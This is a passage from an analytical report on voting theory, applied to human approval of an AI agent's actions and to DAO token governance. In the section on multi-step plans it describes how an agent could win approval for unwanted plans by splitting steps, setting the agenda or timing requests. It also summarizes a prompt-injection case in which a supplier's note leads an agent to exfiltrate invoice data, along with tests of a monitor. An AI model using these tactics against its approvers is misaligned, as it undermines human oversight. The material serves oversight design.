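In the jury of twelve, nobody listens in 29% of cases. Mukhopadhaya made the harsher assumption that a jury gains nothing from its verdict when no member listens, even though half of those verdicts would be right by chance. Jurors then have more reason to listen, and accuracy is highest with three jurors. Once Bag and colleagues subtract the effort all jurors put into listening, a single juror does best under either assumption.

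In this example, a small change in the effort of listening changes the result. If that effort were equivalent to 9% of the value of a correct verdict instead of 10%, three attentive jurors would have no reason to stop listening, and their majority would be right 84.4% of the time. Making proposals a little easier to check could therefore do more than adding approvers. Bag and colleagues also find equilibria in which a few jurors share the work and the rest never listen. The extra members then have no effect on accuracy. If four of a fund's five signers simply follow the auditor, the fund pays for five signatures but has the auditor's error rates.

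The approval threshold also affects the incentive to read. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of harmful transfers when they read. If the other two read, the third reviewer's refusal decides whether a harmful transfer goes through 32% of the time under 2-of-3, but only 4% of the time under 3-of-3, because both colleagues must have wrongly approved it. If the other two sign without reading, the third reviewer's refusal has no effect under 2-of-3 but blocks the transfer under 3-of-3. Unanimity therefore needs only one careful reader, but each member has less reason to read if they expect the others to do so.

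Economists disagree about which design deals with this best. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, finds that requiring a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, regardless of its cost. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, conclude that the most accurate committee must be small, in a model that allows payments to members. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, is more favourable to unanimity because the designer can choose the members. In Zhao's model, more polarized committees gather more information. The best committee uses a unanimity rule and has one moderately biased member, who in effect decides, and others strongly biased the other way, who supply information. For the common fund, that suggests pairing a manager who wants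 bills paid with auditors who dislike paying them.

### When abstaining is sensible

Uninformed members may have a good reason to abstain even when voting costs nothing. Suppose three members decide on a transfer by majority. One has called the payee and knows whether the account is genuine, while the other two know nothing and would vote at random. The group is always right if those two abstain, but if both vote, they outvote the informed member a quarter of the time. Their votes can only change the result from right to wrong.

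*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) models a two-candidate election in which less informed voters with no partisan preference would rather abstain than vote for either side, and a substantial part of the electorate does so. Low turnout in a DAO therefore doesn't prove neglect. But abstaining is safe only if the informed voters want what the abstainers want. A token holder trying to pass a proposal that enables theft is well informed about it but has opposing interests, and each abstention increases that holder's share of the votes cast.

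### How unanimity can silence a doubt

When all approvers must agree, one refusal stops a harmful action. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that this protection can fail because the unanimity rule changes how sensible people vote. In their model, a jury convicts only if every juror votes guilty, so a juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty. A strategic juror will therefore treat those votes as evidence.

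Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and each juror receives a private clue that is right two times in three. A juror whose clue points to innocence puts the chance of guilt at 33%. If two other jurors follow their clues and both vote guilty, there are two clues for guilt and one against, so the chance rises to 67%. If six others do the same, it rises to 97%. The juror concludes that a vote to acquit would change the verdict only when the defendant was probably guilty, and so votes guilty.

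If everyone reasons this way, a guilty vote no longer reveals much about the voter's clue. In equilibrium, jurors with an innocent clue vote guilty 32% of the time in a jury of three and 66% of the time in a jury of six. These juries convict 16% and 21% of innocent defendants, respectively, compared with 3.7% and 0.14% if every juror voted honestly.

A false approval at an approval gate is like a wrongful conviction, since both require everyone's consent. An approver who finds the new account slightly odd may think, "If the other six are satisfied, I have probably misread something." Whether this is reasonable depends on the stakes and the group's size. In the fund's case, 3-of-3 is the best rule only when theft is so common that two approvals do not outweigh one refusal, and then the doubter should still refuse. In a 7-of-7 group with the same error rates, six approvals and one doubt multiply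 the odds that a transfer is good by about 1,000, so the doubter should approve. Approvers therefore suppress their doubts mainly where a unanimity rule is stricter than the stakes justify.

The arithmetic also holds only if the other approvers have read the proposal and judged it separately. If they signed without reading it, their approvals are not evidence that the transfer is sound, and the doubter who defers to them overrides the only person who actually reviewed it.

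### What discussion changes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors never talk, and a single dissent produces an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) shows that unanimity can work well if either assumption is changed. If a split jury leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote can also matter when all the others vote to acquit, so the juror no longer has to assume that they all saw signs of guilt. If jurors can talk first, those with doubts can share them before the binding vote. With either change, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. An approval gate can copy the mistrial by requiring a phone call to the payee and a new set of approvers whenever the vote is split.

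Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, go further and allow any form of discussion before the vote. They prove that all voting thresholds then permit the same set of equilibrium outcomes, except the two extremes, where one member alone can force or block a decision. In a five-member group, for example, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same whether a decision requires two, three or four votes. The members settle the matter in discussion and then all vote the same way. Nobody gains by voting differently, because one vote cannot change the result. Under unanimity one vote can, so there are fewer equilibrium outcomes.

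However, the theorem compares what could happen under each rule and does not predict that a group will reach a good decision. As *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out, the proof also relies on members all voting the same way because no single vote would change the outcome, and people might not vote that way. Members must also want to share what they know. According to *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, unanimity can support full sharing only if all members know that they have identical preferences. A bribed approver breaks that condition, and so does the suspicion that there is one. The problem is worse in large token votes. Odora, in *Deliberation and Voting*, finds that when voters' interests partly conflict and the electorate is large enough, truthful discussion is not an equilibrium under any voting rule.

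### The laboratory test

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the argument about unanimity with paid volunteers. The experiment compared juries of three and six, majority and unanimity rules, and votes with and without prior deliberation in the form of a straw poll. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict even though their private clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, and without deliberation the rate of wrongful convictions under unanimity fell from 19% with three jurors to 3% with six. In the straw polls, participants revealed much of their private information, though less than Coughlan's theory implies.

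A newer experiment helps to explain the gap. Çelebi and Penczynski, in *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, had 96 participants guess which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Pairs of participants acted as single jurors and sent each other messages, from which research assistants judged how deeply each person had reasoned. About 21% chose more or less at random, 49% simply followed the ball they had drawn, and some 30% considered when their vote would matter. Under conditions that match the example above, the results were:

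| | Three jurors: theory | Three jurors: observed | Six jurors: theory | Six jurors: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes guilty despite an innocent clue | 32% | 32% | 66% | 36% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 16% | 16% | 21% | 2% |

Larger juries made the problem harder, and participants reasoned less strategically. At the observed voting rates, a juror in the group of six votes to convict an innocent defendant about 57% of the time, but all six do so together less than 4% of the time. The same rates imply that such a jury would acquit about three quarters of guilty defendants. If an AI agent's actions required unanimous approval, real voters may similarly let through few harmful actions but block most good ones.

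This is good evidence that unanimity does not make false approvals more common, at least among people who have independent information. But it is not evidence that approvers will read proposals, because every participant received a clue without having to work for it and would have saved little time by ignoring it.

### Quorums that reward staying at home

A turnout quorum is supposed to stop a small minority from deciding for everyone. If votes against a proposal also count towards it, opponents can sometimes win by not voting. Suppose a DAO is voting on a transfer, and it has 10 million tokens and a quorum of 400,000. Holders of 300,000 tokens support the transfer and holders of 150,000 oppose it. If both groups vote, turnout is 450,000 and the transfer passes by two to one. If the opponents don't vote, turnout is only 300,000 and the transfer fails.

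The tactic is risky. Suppose the opponents hold 450,000 tokens and do not vote because they expect low turnout among supporters, but supporters cast 420,000 votes. The transfer passes, although the opponents could have defeated it by voting.

Compound's and OpenZeppelin's quorums both avoid this flaw because neither counts votes against. But OpenZeppelin's does count abstentions, so a voter who formally abstains because they feel uninformed can supply the missing part of the quorum and help a transfer pass, whereas not voting cannot. An uninformed holder who wants to stay neutral therefore has to know whether the software counts abstentions toward the quorum.

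### Why a vote that rarely matters is cheap

The low chance that one vote will decide the outcome discourages reading and also lowers the price of a vote. In the earlier example of a DAO with 10,000 equal holders, each holder stands to lose $200 if the $2 million transfer passes. Even if everyone knows the transfer is a theft, a holder who thinks one vote has a 0.8% chance of deciding the outcome loses only $1.60 on average by selling it. An attacker who pays $2 each for 5,001 votes spends about $10,000 and takes $2 million, while the sellers together lose about $1 million.

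Holders who realize that the attacker needs exactly 5,001 votes might each demand the full $200. The attacker would then spend about $1 million and still keep about $1 million, because under majority rule the attacker has to compensate only about half of the victims. If the transfer needed every holder's consent, the bribes would cost as much as the theft brought in.

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó described a cheaper method in *Bribing Voters* (2007). The attacker offers every holder $1 for a yes vote, or $201 if that vote turns out to be pivotal. Selling leaves each holder a dollar better off whatever the others do. Everyone accepts, so the transfer passes by 10,000 to 0. No vote is pivotal, so the attacker pays $10,000. The attacker must be able to check how people voted, which a public blockchain makes easy, and holders must believe the promise.

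A small group of named approvers has fewer people to bribe, but each may demand more. *A Capture Theory of Committees* models an interested party that pays committee members to approve a project. Requiring members to account for their votes, for example with a laborious expert report, forces that party to offer larger bribes. When members must pay for information, only one of them becomes informed, as in other free-rider models. The committee's designer still does best to include uninformed members, because they raise the total cost of bribery. Extra signers can therefore protect a fund against corruption even when they don't help it spot mistakes.

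### What voting records can test

Several of these predictions can be tested against DAOs' public records. If stakes and influence drive participation, turnout should rise with the size of a holding, the sum at risk and the closeness of the vote. If small holders turn out as often as large ones, or take no more interest in a $2 million transfer than in a $2,000 one, the financial account of voting is wrong or badly incomplete. Rational ignorance and the swing voter's curse both predict low turnout, but they predict different responses when a DAO makes voting free and easy. If the abstainers return, fees and effort were keeping them away. If well-informed holders vote and the others still abstain, the swing voter's curse is the better explanation.

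Where opposing votes count towards the quorum, opponents should stay away most often when turnout is likely to fall just short of it. This should not happen under Compound's rule, which does not count opposing votes towards the quorum. The theory of bribery predicts that small holders will sell their votes for much less than their share of the expected loss, and this can be tested with data on vote prices.

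The strategic account of unanimity implies that each member refuses comparable proposals less often when everyone must approve than when a majority is enough. This cannot be tested with multisig records that show only completed transactions, because they leave out the refusals.

It is hard to tell from a vote count whether voters read the proposal. A vote of 10,000 to 0 could follow a thorough discussion, careless signing, a successful bribe or an obviously good proposal. Finding out who read it would take other evidence, such as signing times or voters' responses to planted test transfers.

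## Approving an agent's plan one step at a time

AI agents often carry out plans with many steps and may ask for approval of each step as they reach it. A voting rule that works well for one yes-or-no vote can go wrong when several votes are linked, or when the agent chooses what the group votes on.

### Why a single yes-or-no vote is the easy case

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of a set of modest conditions. The method must accept any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent group ranking, and put one option above another if everyone does. It must also compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and must not always copy one person's ranking. Majority voting can fail the consistency condition, because one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z,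 and a third Z to X.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that always picks one winner, without using chance or letting one voter decide every outcome, sometimes rewards a voter for misstating their preferences.

Neither theorem applies to a choice between approving and refusing one action. A cycle needs at least three options, and with only two, a voter who backs the one they like less can only help it win. (The strategic jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model are a different case, because they all want the correct verdict and are unsure of the facts.)

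May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave an argument for majority rule in this setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four requirements. The rule must handle every combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. A shift of votes towards one option must also never hurt that option and must always break a tie in its favour.

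A token vote treats voters unequally. A 3-of-3 threshold favors refusal, which is the outcome unless all three voters approve. The Encyclopedia notes that such a default may be justifiable, as with the presumption of innocence. May's theorem therefore supports majority rule at an approval gate only if approval and refusal deserve equal treatment, which depends on how common harmful actions are and how serious each kind of error is.

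### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the agent proposes moving the common fund's payment records to new software. Its three approvers agree that the plan is safe if, and only if, the backup is sound and the fund can reverse the change.

| Approver | Is the backup sound? | Can the fund reverse the change? | Is the plan safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
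| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each approver is consistent, but the majority accepts both claims and rejects the conclusion that the plan should go ahead. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The plan goes ahead if the group votes on the two claims and draws the conclusion from the results, but it stops if the group votes on the plan itself.

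Approvers who vote on each claim separately approve more unsafe plans than those who vote on the plan as a whole, but they block fewer safe ones. Suppose each approver judges each claim correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the backup is sound but the change is irreversible, approvers accept the unsafe plan 9.3% of the time when they vote on the claims and 6.9% of the time when they vote on the plan. If the backup is sound and the change is reversible, they block the safe plan 19.7% of the time when they vote on the claims and 29.5% of the time when they vote on the plan. An agent that requests separate approvals for the backup and the reversal procedure, and starts work once it has both, is using the more permissive method of voting on the claims.

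Linked votes also bring back the incentive to misstate one's views. Approver B thinks the backup is sound but the plan is unsafe. B can stop the plan by voting against the backup, which turns a 2–1 majority for the backup into a 2–1 majority against it.

The order of the votes can also change the result, even if no approver changes their mind. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies groups that treat earlier decisions as binding. If the three approvers first accept the backup and then the reversal procedure, they must conclude that the plan is safe. If they first decide that the plan is unsafe and then accept the backup, they must conclude that the change is irreversible, although two of them believe it is reversible. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which result the group reaches.

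Replacing majority rule with another formula does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike, apply the same rule to every claim, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. It can give one person the final say, which means returning to a single approver such as the treasurer, or it can decide in advance which claims take priority.

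A third option is to require more than a simple majority. With three linked questions, a threshold above two thirds prevents contradictions, but the group may end up with no view on some of them. In a group of three, that threshold requires unanimity, so the approvers in the example would endorse none of the three statements. List and Pettit warn that such a rule can leave a group unable to act. This is less of a drawback at an approval gate, where the action stays on hold if the group reaches no decision.

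### Most approvers can lose on most steps

Voting on each step separately can cause problems even when the steps have no logical connection. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that most voters can be on the losing side of most votes. The table below is based on an example with five voters and three issues from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025).

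| Approver | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | |

If all the steps matter equally to the approvers, the complete plan would fail 3–2 in a single vote. The agent can get it approved by submitting each step for a separate vote, without hiding or misstating anything.

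The paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes across the steps. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) calls this the "Rule of Three-Fourth". It holds because more than half the voters can lose on more than half the steps only if over a quarter of all the votes are on losing sides. In the example, the winning side averages only 60%. Approval software could track this average and call a vote on the whole plan when it falls below 75%.

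### The power to write the proposal

An agent that drafts its own proposals decides which option the approvers see. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public body, such as a school authority, that proposes a budget which voters can only accept or reject. They called this body the agenda setter, and the theory became known as the setter model.

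Suppose the fund's members disagree about how much the agent should spend on a security upgrade, and the median member wants $40,000. If they reject the proposal, the agent spends nothing. If members dislike overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, the median member finds $80,000 no worse than zero. Everyone who wants more than $40,000 also accepts $80,000, so the agent can win approval for any amount up to twice what the median member wants.

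The worse a refusal would be for the voters, the more the proposer can get. If refusal left last year's budget of $30,000 in place, the agent could get at most $50,000, but if it left $40,000 in place, the agent could gain nothing. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this in Oregon, where school districts could raise a sum based on their 1916 spending without a vote. They predicted that districts with a low 1916 figure would spend more, other things being equal, because their voters faced a worse result if they refused.

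The model assumes that the proposer wants the largest possible budget and knows what the voters want, that everyone votes, and that there is only one vote. Rosenthal acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (1990) that these assumptions are very restrictive. Even an agent that doesn't want money for its own sake may value extra spending more than the members do if its task is to make the system secure, and it could use past votes to estimate how much they will accept.

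The model may understate the agent's power in one respect. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes what happens after a refusal, but an agent that runs the fund's systems can affect this. If it asks to renew a service on the day the contract expires, refusal means losing the service. A lone treasurer would face the same pressure, but could tell the agent to come back with a $40,000 version more quickly than a group of voters could.

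Repeated proposals give the agent even more power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, studied a proposer who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. Their example has four options and three voters. Here the options are the fund's current bank and banks X, Y and Z, and the agent prefers Z:

| Approver | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
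|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current bank | Z | Y | X |
| 2 | Y | X | Current bank | Z |
| 3 | X | Current bank | Z | Y |

The agent first proposes moving to X, and approvers 2 and 3 agree. It then proposes Y, which approvers 1 and 2 support, and finally Z, which approvers 1 and 3 support. The fund ends up at Z, although all three approvers would rather have stayed at the current bank.

Knowing in advance that there will be three rounds does not protect the approvers. They can work out that accepting X leads to Z and refusing it leads to Y, but approvers 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, so they vote for X. Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the proposer always gets its favourite option if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. This condition usually holds when a decision has three or more separate dimensions, such as cost, speed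 and risk. The proposer has more power when there is a fixed deadline than when the question can be reopened indefinitely.

### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden plan

Even approvers who agree completely about what an agent must not do can approve a forbidden plan one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

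Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also states the combined effect of the steps in one sentence, for example that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows, and links to the events that support this statement. A separate monitor supplies the information by recording what the agent does and which files it used to make each new one. The monitor never relies on the agent's own account.

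They tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, divided equally among four designs. Each person reviewed 12 requests alone, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
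| Ledger with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design. Real approvers may do worse than these volunteers, since harmful requests are usually rare and people who approve many good ones tend to stop looking closely.

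The experiment did not test groups, but Condorcet's arithmetic suggests that voting would not have helped reviewers who saw only the short description. If each reviewer independently approves 55% of harmful requests, a group of three that decides by majority approves 57.5%. Showing one reviewer the full history would be far more useful than adding two reviewers who see only the next step.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without human review. They tested two small open-weight models against 120 attacks each. Blocking reduced the number of successful attacks from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, while each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Removing the monitor's memory of earlier steps reduced the share of cumulative violations it detected from 86% to 20%. These are strong results for a check without human review, but the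 attacks came from only 24 templates, and the monitor needs complete and trustworthy records of the agent's actions.

### Three remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to vote on the whole plan. The approvers in the software example would then reject it 2–1, and those in Anscombe's example would reject it 3–2. If a plan has already changed several times, the group should vote between the latest version and the original arrangement. In the bank example, that vote would go 3–0 for the current bank.

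However, a long plan takes longer to read, and an agent often has to change its plan as it learns more. Each important change then requires a new vote, or the approval no longer covers what the agent does. A single vote also forces approvers to either accept a bad step along with nine good ones or reject all ten, and an agent can exploit this by bundling a step they would refuse with steps they want. The group may also be unable to explain its decision. If the fund's members ask why it refused the new software, it can't point to its majority views on the backup and the reversal procedure, because both favour approval. A group that must give reasons may therefore prefer to vote on the claims, even though this lets through more unsafe plans.

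Limits set in advance can be enforced as fast as the agent acts. A spending cap of $40,000 would stop the agent from obtaining $80,000, and a ban on sending out raw invoice data can apply to every step. The limits must cover the combined effect of all the steps, because an agent that needs approval only for payments above $100,000 could make twenty payments of $99,000. Somebody must also foresee the danger and accept that some legitimate actions will be blocked. When Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor incomplete records and had it block whatever it could not assess, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks went through. Separate votes on limits can also conflict. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June, and by September has to consider cutting everything else.

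If approvers can amend a proposal or demand alternatives, the setter no longer has sole control over which options get a vote. A member could propose $40,000 against the agent's $80,000 and win. This works well for a single sum of money if each member has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the median member's ideal amount then beats every other amount, and again nobody gains by exaggerating.

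When alternative plans differ in cost, speed and risk, the group is again choosing among three or more options, which allows the cycles and strategic voting described by Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems. Romer and Rosenthal point out that open competition between proposals may produce no stable winner, whereas a take-it-or-leave-it vote always produces a decision. Alternatives also take time and expertise to prepare. If the agent writes them all, it can make the plan it favours look better by offering only worse alternatives, so at least one should come from a person or system that the agent does not control.

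## Who votes and who decides in DAOs

*Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 there were more than 13,000 DAOs, with about $24.5 billion in their treasuries. Most of their votes are public, so DAOs offer the best evidence on how approval by token vote works in practice. The records show how many token holders vote and how few can decide the outcome.

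### How researchers build the data

A blockchain permanently records every token transfer, change of delegate, proposal and on-chain vote. To read these records, researchers often run an archive node, a computer that stores every past state of the blockchain, and decode the entries using the published code of each DAO's smart contracts. For *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), Messias and Ide collected about 5.6 million token transfers and 55,776 votes up to June 2025 from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. Many other votes take place on Snapshot, a website that checks how many tokens a voter holds but stores the votes outside the blockchain, so voting is free. Researchers download these votes from Snapshot.

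Most DAOs are too inactive to study. In *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues (2025) started with 5,999 DAOs from existing lists, but so few had on-chain voting and recent activity that they compiled a new sample of 50. The published figures therefore come mainly from active and often wealthy DAOs.

The log also records voters by address, so power looks more dispersed than it is when one person votes from many addresses. Ownership can look too concentrated, because an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address.

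### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose the common fund's DAO has 10 million tokens. Holders have registered 2 million of them to vote, and they cast 500,000 votes on the $2 million transfer. Three holders cast 300,000 of those votes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens registered to vote | 2 million of 10 million | 20% |
| Turnout on the proposal | 500,000 of 2 million registered tokens | 25% |
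| Holdings of the three biggest voters | 300,000 of 10 million | 3% |
| Votes cast by the three biggest voters | 300,000 of 500,000 | 60% |

The three voters own very little of the DAO, but together they decide the result. Turnout also depends on which tokens are counted, falling from 25% to 5% if unregistered tokens are included.

Some studies define "participation" differently. Meneguzzo and colleagues count the share of members who have ever voted or made a proposal, and find a median of 4.16% across their 50 DAOs. This measure counts addresses instead of tokens, and it treats someone who voted once, years ago, as an active member. It shows that most holders never vote, but not how much voting power is used in a typical decision.

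### Why most tokens cannot vote

People who buy governance tokens often cannot vote with them immediately. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 Ethereum DAOs, using token data from 1 September 2025. They chose DAOs that were open to the public, had large treasuries and had recently held a vote. In 36 of them, token holders must register an address before they can vote. Registration helps prevent tokens in a DAO's own treasury, and tokens that employees have received but not yet earned, from being used to vote.

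Pahari and colleagues report that holders in these 36 DAOs have registered an average of 21% of outstanding tokens, meaning those outside treasuries and employee lock-ups. This figure is probably too low, because it matches the average of the percentages in the study's main table, which include treasury and unearned tokens in the total. Dividing by outstanding tokens alone gives roughly 28%. Either way, most tokens cannot be used to vote. Only four of the 36 DAOs have more than half of their outstanding tokens registered, and two of them, Nouns and DxDao, register tokens automatically.

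Apathy is only part of the explanation. On average, centralized exchanges hold over 10% of outstanding tokens, and lending services and automated exchanges hold another 3.5%. Their customers usually cannot vote with these tokens. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, such services hold more tokens than all registered voters combined. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap in 2022, but withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Pahari and colleagues suggest letting exchanges give each customer their share of the votes, as some stockbrokers do.

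Only two of the 48 DAOs, Goldfinch and Nexus Mutual, check voters' identities. Anyone can own Goldfinch tokens, but holders must pass an identity check to vote, and they have registered only 0.43% of all tokens. Nexus Mutual requires the check before anyone can own tokens, and its holders have registered 72%. A comparison of two DAOs is weak evidence, but it suggests that an organization can identify its voters without losing most of them if it checks identities when people join.

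### How locking tokens gives votes to intermediaries

In 15 of the DAOs, holders who register must also stake their tokens, which means locking them so that they cannot be sold for a time. This discourages people from buying tokens for a single vote and selling them right after. To get the most votes and the largest share of profits, holders must lock their tokens for four years in Curve, Angle and Frax, and for one year in Balancer.

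Many holders want the profits without the wait, so they give their tokens to an intermediary. The intermediary locks the tokens, renews the lock and gives the holder a substitute token that can be sold at any time. It takes a fee and receives all the votes. As a result, Pahari and colleagues found that one intermediary has more than half of the voting power in three DAOs and almost half in a fourth:

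| DAO | Intermediary | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Balancer | Aura | 65% |
| Angle | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Curve | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | Convex | 46% |

Unless these intermediaries divide their votes among their own members, the first three can together decide any majority vote, like the 51% holder in the earlier example. Yet most of the people who bear the losses from a bad decision are holders who gave up their votes.

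### Whether delegates make votes better informed

Delegation could solve the problem of unread proposals by letting a few people study each one on behalf of thousands. But it concentrates power, because in most DAOs an address can delegate to only one other address. Pahari and colleagues found that the ten most powerful voters have more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs they studied. Delegation increases the top ten's share by more than five percentage points in a fifth of the DAOs, and by 19.5 points in Gitcoin. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it makes almost no difference, so large holdings explain much of the concentration. In 0x Protocol, which lets holders split their votes among several delegates, delegation makes power less concentrated.

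Holders may choose delegates for their prominence. Messias and Ide note that Tally, a website where holders choose delegates, lists the most powerful first by default. Half of the delegated votes are held by 16 delegates in Uniswap and by 13 in Compound. Messias and Ide also conclude that delegates' priorities often differ from those of the people they represent. But this finding relies on forum posts from only 391 addresses, out of more than 86,000 delegates listed on Tally, and people who write in forums are unlikely to be typical.

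There is little direct evidence that delegates study what they vote on. Messias and Ide cite work by Fang and colleagues, who found that people become more active after others delegate to them, but also tend to follow the majority. They also cite a study of Uniswap by Bongaerts and colleagues, in which delegates attracted more votes after their proposals had succeeded. This could reward either good judgment or proposing only what is sure to pass. Neither study shows whether a delegate would spot a stolen account number in an agent's proposal.

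### Who the largest holders and voters are

Born, Gati and colleagues tried to identify the main holders and voters in four DAOs for *Who to regulate?*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026. Aave and MakerDAO run lending services. The other two are Uniswap and Ampleforth, which issues a digital currency whose supply adjusts automatically. The researchers compared token holdings in late 2022 with those in May 2023.

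In both periods, the 100 largest addresses held between 82% and 94% of each DAO's tokens. But these shares overstate how much power a few people have. Addresses that belong to Uniswap itself held 43% of its tokens in 2022, and exchanges held 22% of Aave's. The researchers could not separate Uniswap's treasury from its founders' and developers' tokens, or an exchange's own tokens from its customers'.

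Most of the leading voters were delegates. To identify the leading voters, the researchers searched forums, social media and programming sites, and used a commercial service that traces cryptocurrency. They could not identify 25 of the 68 top voters up to December 2022, or 23 of the 50 in the following months. Those they identified were mainly private individuals, blockchain companies, student societies and investment firms.

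In Uniswap, 18 top voters controlled votes equal to 14.3% of the tokens in circulation. That is about 10.9% of all tokens, or 2.7 times the 4% quorum that OpenZeppelin calls the most common. If an unidentified voter helped approve a theft, neither the DAO's other members nor a court would know whom to question.

These data were almost three years old when the paper came out, so some of the unidentified voters may have since become known or stopped voting. Their age matters less for the finding on concentration, because Pahari and colleagues found similar concentration of voting power in 2025.

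### Turnout and the few voters who can decide

Data on turnout for individual proposals is scarcer than data on token ownership. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Cong and colleagues that puts average participation at 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in corporations. Born and colleagues cite studies with rates as low as 5–10% of eligible voters. If these are shares of all tokens, a typical vote only just meets a 4% quorum.

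The evidence on who casts the votes is better. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, studied 570 DAOs that voted on Snapshot between July 2020 and September 2024. Using weekly averages for each DAO, they found that the median number of voters on a proposal was 28 and that the three largest voters cast 67.6% of the votes on average. In almost three quarters of cases, those three cast at least half of the votes and could decide the outcome if they agreed. Measured by the sum of the squares of all voters' shares, voting power in a typical DAO is about as concentrated as it would be among four equal voters.

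Older research found much the same. According to Pahari and colleagues, Fritsch and colleagues observed that in most of the DAOs they studied, three addresses had more than half of the votes cast. Meneguzzo and colleagues report that Feichtinger and colleagues found that fewer than ten participants had control in 17 of the 21 voting systems they examined.

*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) notes that in both of these older studies, holders with enough votes to change the result rarely did so. This may be because large and small voters usually agree, or because small holders see no point in voting against a large one.

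Cost explains some of the low turnout. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), another study of the same 48 DAOs, found that more people take part in Uniswap's free preliminary polls than in its binding votes, which require a blockchain fee. This supports the prediction that some abstainers return when voting is free, but it does not show that they read the proposals, which takes just as long.

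### Why nearly every proposal passes

DAO members seldom reject what comes to a vote. Event counts that Messias and Ide collected up to June 2025 show how many proposals the software carried out in four DAOs, including Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which manages readable names for blockchain addresses:

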